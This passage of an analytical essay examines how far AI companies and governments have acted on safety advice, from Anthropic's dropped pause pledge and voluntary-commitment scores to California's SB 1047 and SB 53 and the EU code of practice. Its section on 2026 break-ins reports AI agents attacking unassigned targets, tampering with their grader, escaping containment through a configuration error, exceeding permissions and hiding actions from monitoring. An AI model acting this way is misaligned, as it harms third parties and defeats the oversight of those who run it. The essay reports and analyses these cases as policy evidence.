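The table has only five cases but six explanatory rows, which would allow 64 combinations even if each row could take only two values. Several of the favourable conditions occur together in the ozone case, so nobody can tell from it how much the ozone hole contributed and how much DuPont's change of mind did. Cost looks like the best predictor here, but one more case could change that.

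A single case can still disprove a general claim. The slow response to climate change shows that expert agreement and official acceptance are not enough for fast action. The ozone case shows that governments can restrain a profitable industry before the science is complete, and the ABM Treaty shows that military rivals can accept restraint.

Researchers can learn a little more from a case by making comparisons within it. Haas and his colleagues compared the same country over time, and countries where experts were active with those where they were not. The British position on ozone provides this kind of evidence, because the science reached London and Washington at about the same time. The method works less well for missile defence. Between 1967 and 1972 Soviet officials heard the American arguments, but the American programme also advanced, so either could explain their change of position.

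People also remember some cases more than others. Montreal and Asilomar are famous because they succeeded, and Bohr's failure is famous because he was right about the arms race. Few people write books about warnings that officials ignored, or about warnings that officials followed but that turned out to be wrong. Nobody has a full list of the warnings scientists have given governments, so nobody can say what share of them worked.

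## Do AI companies keep to advice they have accepted?

AI companies have made safety promises for years, and some of those promises have become expensive to keep. Their record therefore covers the last of the six steps from advice to conduct, which the experiments on officials left out. It also allows a rough test of whether leaders who fear AI run their companies differently from those who don't.

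### Why a convinced developer may carry on

Suppose a developer believes the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%. It thinks pausing alone would cut the risk to 19%, because its rivals would carry on, and a joint pause would cut it to 10%. It would also lose money and influence by pausing, which it will accept only if the risk falls by at least three percentage points. It therefore refuses to pause alone but agrees to pause with everyone else, although its beliefs about the danger are the same in both cases.

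A more frightening argument might not change its choice. If a campaigner convinced the developer that all three risks were twice as high (40%, 38% and 20%), a lone pause would still gain only two points. The campaigner might do better to change what the developer expects its rivals to do. If p is the chance that they would follow its example, the expected fall in risk, in percentage points, is

1 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 1 + 9p

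This reaches three when p is 2/9, so the developer will go first if it sees more than about a 22% chance that the others will follow.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals might even expect that pausing alone would raise the risk, because a less careful company would take the lead. Altman gave Musk a similar reason for starting OpenAI. A company may therefore believe the warnings and still keep training larger models, and one that stops may have found a way to do so without giving up much.

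### Staff, outsiders and a board

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees told the chief executive in a signed letter that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

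Google's managers already knew the moral objections when they took the contract. The letter made keeping it riskier, because skilled AI engineers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere. Maven was therefore mainly a case of pressure, though the engineers had to believe the argument before they would threaten to leave. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google kept its ban on weapons work until February 2025, when it removed the ban from its principles, citing global competition over AI.

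People outside the companies had less success in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Musk, but no frontier developer announced a pause. Musk was setting up his own AI company, xAI, at about the same time. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so OpenAI may have roughly met the letter's request for part of those six months, though for its own reasons. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had paused or was just between models as usual.

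The letter called on the companies to use the six months to write shared safety rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so researchers would have learned little from them. On his account, the letter failed because it was premature, so competition would not have been the only obstacle.

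A non-profit controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive, a power no campaigner had. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

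The episode was an imperfect test of safety advice. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concern about product safety. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86bn, and they stood to lose that money if the company fell apart. But the episode did show that directors with the formal authority to stop a company may be unable to use it if the staff and the main investor can go elsewhere. The same kind of staff leverage that had restrained Google defeated the OpenAI directors whose job was to restrain the company.

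### How outsiders score the promises

Some promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. The following May, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said the team never received that much. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

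Most promises are vaguer. Sixteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the White House drew up in 2023, covering matters such as testing, security and research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company against detailed criteria based on the commitments, using what the company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

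These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so publicly would still score zero. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company with a low score kept its promise, which makes the promise easy to abandon later.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Each company was to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. Twenty companies eventually signed, and twelve had published a framework by late 2025. SaferAI, the non-profit whose ratings Segerie cites, graded those twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, so companies evidently found it much easier to publish a framework than to set definite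 limits in it.

Google showed how a company can interpret such a promise to suit itself. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing a safety report. In a letter that PauseAI organised, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental and said it was honouring its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts reads evidence on dozens of indicators, including the companies' survey answers, and gives letter grades. The table shows the index's December 2025 grades beside SaferAI's July 2025 percentages.

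| Company | SaferAI, risk management | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |

No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and the experts it invites may be stricter than others. But SaferAI used a different method and also put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

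The heads of the three companies with the best overall grades had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and nobody from Meta had. This suggests that believing in the danger makes some difference to how a company acts. xAI is the exception, since Musk had warned about AI for longer than almost any other executive and his company is near the bottom of both lists. Five companies are too few to be sure, and the top three also have more money for safety staff, which may explain their grades. And because the grades only compare companies with each other, they can't show whether a company that believes in the danger does enough about it.

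### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out safety measures that had to be in place before its models reached each new level of ability. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training more capable models until they were, whatever its rivals did.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

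Kaplan gave the same reason as the developer in the example who refused to pause alone. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's leaders became less worried about AI between 2023 and 2026. They had come to think that keeping the pledge would harm the company more and achieve less, because rivals had caught up and no government had required those rivals to stop too. The change also served Anthropic's commercial interests, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from those interests and how much from the leaders' new view of the pledge.

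Anthropic can say in its defence that it announced the change openly. But people who had defended the company partly because of the pledge learned that it could withdraw the pledge. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead also gives the least protection when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

### Break-ins and pauses

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to tamper with the program grading them. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits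 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Both companies then held back some of their work. The table shows the main steps and what had become of them by early December.

| Announced | Step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | The large run went ahead from 28 August |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises outside evaluators access like an employee's | Six evaluators had it by 15 October |
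| 12 September | OpenAI promises the same | It signed narrower agreements with four groups by 16 November |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic puts off training its next model by at least six weeks | Training is due to begin in January |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) on models it meant to release. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. The break-ins are the obvious cause of both decisions. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers, so even a company that dismissed talk of extinction would have had good reason to stop and repair its test environments.

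OpenAI paused training in September after a new escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their enclosures, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training eleven days after the escape but did not announce this until 23 October.

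OpenAI says it did what it had said it would, but it alone judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The day before the announcement, Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that in a review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually used, but according to The Straits Times they had not verified this.

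In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Shelving it probably cost OpenAI more than a short pause would have, because developers earn their money from releases and rivals were bringing out new models that same month. But customers also don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so the decision is consistent with Green-Lowe's argument that developers readily adopt safety measures that make a product more reliable.

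### Letting the evaluators in

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet.

Most of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and governments, but Anthropic could take the first step alone by admitting the outside evaluators that it and OpenAI both promised that month. Amodei calls them embedded evaluators and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk agreed with him too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead.

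Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined passages. METR may object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is checking Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

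Even these terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. That is a sensible reason to use evaluators. They also cost much less than slowing down, and according to CNA, the companies present them as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down.

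Two months after Altman's promise, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of the group's staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo may publicly describe the limits OpenAI placed on its work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

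These are serious investigations by competent people, but they are not what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's review would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but it quotes the terms from the announcements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the project but agrees that it isn't what Altman promised. It adds that OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary accord it had signed with the White House and didn't mention Altman's promise.

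Observers disagree about whether OpenAI had to make the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the company admitted that political pressure forced it to act, but the sentence it quotes says only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing the company to do anything. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its models. Four agreements must have taken more than a week to negotiate, so the suit can't have prompted them. But OpenAI's lawyers had probably expected legal trouble since July, and a company facing it would want to show that outsiders were checking its work.

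### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic held back a model without waiting for its rivals. In Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei says the company needed more time to protect its technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. He called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own use of another. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei described all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

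Anthropic disclosed the delay in training its latest AI model on 26 October, among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's post on the blog Tech Trenches. Later headlines, such as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), made the delay sound like new restraint. The post also complains that outsiders never saw the original date and so cannot check that it moved. It still concludes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

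He is less convinced that the delay hurt Anthropic. The company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and its share price rose about 7% on the day the delay made the news. Part of that rise came from index funds that had to buy the stock, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. But the price would probably have fallen if shareholders had expected Anthropic to lose its position because of a six-week delay. Shareholders also benefit from better protection against theft, since the models are the company's most valuable property.

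The delay still counts in Anthropic's favour because it went somewhat beyond what the company had promised. After February, its policy no longer required it to slow down unless it had a significant lead, and most observers think its lead is small. Six weeks is a real concession in such a close race, if the company would otherwise have started in November.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety work. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the second essay he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes,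 optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate today's from dangerously capable ones. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Amodei himself wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days per model, or 12 to 18 months over six generations. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the one he proposes for everyone.

### What moved the companies

Amodei had heard the arguments for a slowdown for years, but he says he was convinced mainly by the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. The timing supports his account, since no frontier developer paused training at outsiders' request in 2023, but two did so within weeks of the break-ins.

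Years of argument may still have prepared the response. Amodei remarks that it would be easy to dismiss the attack, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. An executive who had never heard of misaligned AI might have treated it as an ordinary security failure and done no more than fix the flaw. The remedy was also ready. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, and cites papers from January 2024 and January 2025 that had already called such tests insufficient. METR, Apollo and Redwood had trained people for this work long before the companies agreed to let them in, much as negotiators already had an ozone treaty under way when the hole appeared.

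On this view, the companies chose their measures because of argument, and the incidents affected the timing. This explains the evaluators better than the pauses, since any company might have thought of pausing after a break-in. It also leaves out the bargaining over terms, in which both companies accepted the principle and then tried to keep as much control as they could. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes their behavior to trade secrets and inconvenience, and says the promise of full access has "not entirely survived contact with reality".

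Pressure from staff is harder to trace. Amodei's September essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI company staff, and seems to take its title from it, but he doesn't list the letter among his reasons. Altman said that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI in the weeks before he backed the idea, so employees may have pushed him to do so. They had already got one executive, Brockman, to stop funding Leading the Future.

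Amodei relies on such pressure to influence his rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost every time, he says, those companies soon became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise a practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The method requires only that a rival want the same engineers, whatever it believes about superintelligence. It works best when adopting a practice would hurt a company less than losing a good recruit, and a long pause would hurt it more.

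Commercial interest also affected what each company chose. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, as Burry did, that Anthropic was asking for a slowdown while it prepared to sell shares. The timing doesn't prove that the concern was false, but neither company took a step that stopped it from selling its main products for long. The pauses ended within weeks, and the evaluators cannot block a release. The shelved model and the delayed training run come closest to a real sacrifice, but only the companies know how much they gave up.

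Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Yet Amodei also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. A joint pause that included China would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he would not, a treaty alone would not win his support, and campaigners would have to change his belief that Anthropic can build superintelligence safely.

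## What governments have done with advice on AI

A law applies to a chief executive whether or not he thinks he can build superintelligence safely, so campaigners who can't change Amodei's mind can still try to get a legislature to restrain Anthropic and its rivals in the same country. Safety groups have been trying this since 2023. California offers the best comparison because its legislature sent the same governor a demanding bill one year and a milder one the next.

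### One governor and two bills

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, came close to what safety groups wanted. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its three sponsors, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, developers of any model that cost over $100m to train would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, put safeguards in place, and have a way to shut it down. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

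OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules that considered where a system was used and that were based on evidence about how AI was developing. Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while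 there was still time to change the bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law firm summary Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law, and the main differences are these:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Signed, 2025 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100m in training costs | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties on developers earning over $500m a year |
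| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Very dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No rule |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No rule |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it targeted the wrong models, also applies to SB 53, which he signed. Both bills use the same computing threshold to identify large models, so this objection can't have been his only reason for the veto. He might answer that targeting the wrong models does less harm when a law mostly requires disclosure. The most important difference between the bills is that SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk to accept.

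Other things changed besides the strength of the request. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state write rules (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Newsom could then sign a bill based on advice he had asked for, which is the political cover Segerie tries to give officials. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and the other large developers fought it less hard. Congress had also done nothing in the meantime, and Newsom had written that federal inaction might justify a law for California alone. The milder text probably made the endorsements easier to get, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the outcome.

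Mowshowitz thinks SB 1047, the stronger bill, required less than its opponents claimed. He argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. If he is right, SB 53 restored a good part of what the veto had blocked. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, a use that Segerie says the EU's AI Act leaves out. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

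SB 53 makes a large developer's promises legally binding while they remain in its published plan. The developer can face a penalty of up to $1m for each violation of the plan, but it may change the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause almost two months after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevents a company from doing that.

### Other states, and the attempts to stop them

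New York followed a similar course with a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments based largely on SB 53. The amendments dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine from $30m to $3m. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two governors have now accepted disclosure requirements and refused a rule against releasing dangerous models, so Newsom's personal views probably don't fully explain the result in California.

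Illinois has its own law, SB 315. A federal bill summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier safety statutes.

Many in the AI industry would rather have one light federal rule than different rules in each state. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Safety groups had campaigned for this, but so had state attorneys general, Republican governors, children's charities and musicians worried about imitations of their voices. The margin exaggerates the support for regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn had withdrawn from a compromise hours earlier, and once the ban was clearly going to fail, its supporters had little reason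 to vote to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

The Trump administration then tried to do the same without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a team of government lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which was mainly about discrimination, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC said the new version lacked many important safety and testing requirements.

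In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill from a member of its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a law much like SB 53 with added protections for children. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia had evidently persuaded the committee, but the Senate's leaders faced opposition from a president their voters liked. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the dispute doesn't seem to have hurt him.

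### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included much of what safety groups were then asking the federal government to do. Developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not give anyone the power to stop a model's release. Because Congress had not voted on the order, Trump could revoke it on his own, and did so on his first day in office in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but had not finalized it.

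Advocates still argue about whether the order was a mistake. Some think it led Republicans to oppose a cause they had no settled view on, and that safety groups should have insisted on supporters from both parties. Others reply that Congress was not going to act soon. They also argue that the order made regulating model training seem normal and gave companies a reason to find problems before they had to report them.

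Republican opposition turned out to be partly about Biden. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration had founded, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. The order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because officials can test a model themselves instead of reading the company's results, but a company can now decline to take part.

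The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to have internal and external auditors assess their companies' safety. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that the accord allowed for later regulation, while Trump encouraged "self-policing". His new Super Intelligence Force, set up to lead federal AI policy, met for the first time in October. Hashim and Irwin report that it commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned one official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. A month earlier, Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Safety groups had asked for most of these measures, but wanted them to be mandatory for companies.

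### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain set up the first government body for testing frontier models. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By November he had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute, with staff recruited from the companies and universities. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it has now operated under three prime ministers.

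The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it can test only what companies choose to show it. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms. More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill. Ministers wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, and a binding law could have threatened both.

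The institute was easier to create and keep. It places little burden on developers, gives the government expertise useful for national security, and creates jobs for people who will defend it. It also keeps producing evidence. The letter that Burnham quoted to MPs in November came from a body that existed because safety advocates were persuasive in 2023, so a modest measure can later help the case for a larger one. But the letter has not yet led to a British law.

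### Europe's code of practice

The European Union went further than Britain. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. The Act is vague about how to meet these duties, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, with comments from around a thousand participants. Bengio co-chaired the part on severe risks. Under the code, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should assess specified dangers, including loss of control, use outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents.

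Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, calling the code legally uncertain and an overreach. The legal obligation behind the code probably explains why so many companies accepted more detailed terms than those they had agreed to in Seoul.

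The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In December, four months after the Commission gained those powers, it was still too early to judge whether it would use them against a large American company, particularly when the US government objects to European technology rules.

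### A cheap measure that stayed voluntary

Governments have been slow to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory, even though it costs little. Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins and check that the customer is legitimate. AI makes screening more important, because someone who uses a model to help design a pathogen still has to obtain the physical DNA. Biosecurity experts have recommended screening for years, AI safety groups support it, and most of the large suppliers have done it voluntarily since about 2009.

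Biden's 2023 order took a step towards requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Under rules written in 2024, scientists with federal grants would have had to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in the spring of 2025. In May 2025 Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. That July his AI Action Plan again called for making screening a condition of federal funding. At the end of 2025 no federal law required suppliers to screen, and British guidance was also voluntary. The European Commission had just proposed compulsory screening, but the proposal was not yet law.

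Hardly anyone opposes screening DNA orders, and suppliers that already do it would benefit from a rule that bound their cheaper competitors. Such a rule seems to have stalled because few people outside the field care about it. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo proposed a law in 2023, but Congress didn't pass it, and voters are unlikely to complain when an official misses a deadline on DNA orders. In the earlier cases of scientists advising governments, cost predicted the outcome fairly well, but DNA screening suggests that even a cheap measure needs someone in power who will insist on it.

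### What carried the measures that passed

This table sorts the measures by how far governments followed the advice:

| Grade | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | The case for SB 1047 | Newsom accepted the danger and vetoed the bill |
| Promised | British law on frontier AI | Not introduced more than two years later |
| Promised | White House Accord | Signed September 2026, no legal force |
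| Done, but not required by law | UK AI Security Institute | Kept by later governments |
| Done, but not required by law | DNA screening | Common among large suppliers |
| Binding | US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Binding | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Binding | New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 |
| Binding | EU rules for general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 |

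Sunak's institute is the best example of officials acting because someone had convinced them, since voters put little pressure on them and no company needed the institute. But ChatGPT had come out only a year earlier and drawn public attention to AI. Sunak also wanted Britain to be a leader in AI, and an institute served that ambition whatever he thought about the risk of extinction.

Industry consent fits more of the cases. Most of the large developers fought SB 1047 but accepted SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the EU code. They had good reason to, because by 2025 several of them were already publishing safety plans like the ones the laws require. Persuasion may have played a part earlier, when safety advocates convinced some companies to write such plans. Legislators then required other companies to do the same. Persuasion can lead to legislation in this way only for practices that at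 least one developer has found tolerable.

Public pressure probably mattered most in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, although much of it came from people worried about children and states' rights. The accord is harder to explain. Trump signed it five weeks before an election in which AI was a growing issue and after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and companies preferred a voluntary agreement to a binding one. Any of these could have led him to sign, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most to him.

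In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that better arguments can raise officials' interest, but only to a limited extent. She says advisers should also offer measures that both reduce the risk and serve an aim the government already has. Her examples include better preparation for emergencies, AI tools that speed up vaccine development, and testing bodies such as the UK institute, which help a government follow the technology and defend the country. She insists that the benefit must be real, because inventing one would be dishonest.

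The record supports her on institutes and on sharing models with the government, both of which survived under leaders who dislike talk of AI safety. The approach is less useful when a government's aims don't include safety. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity prices down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. An adviser could present rules for chatbots as a way to protect children, but a rule about losing control of a model doesn't obviously fit any of these aims. An adviser also can't present a pause on building AI systems as a way to beat China in a race to build them.

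### Congress after the break-ins

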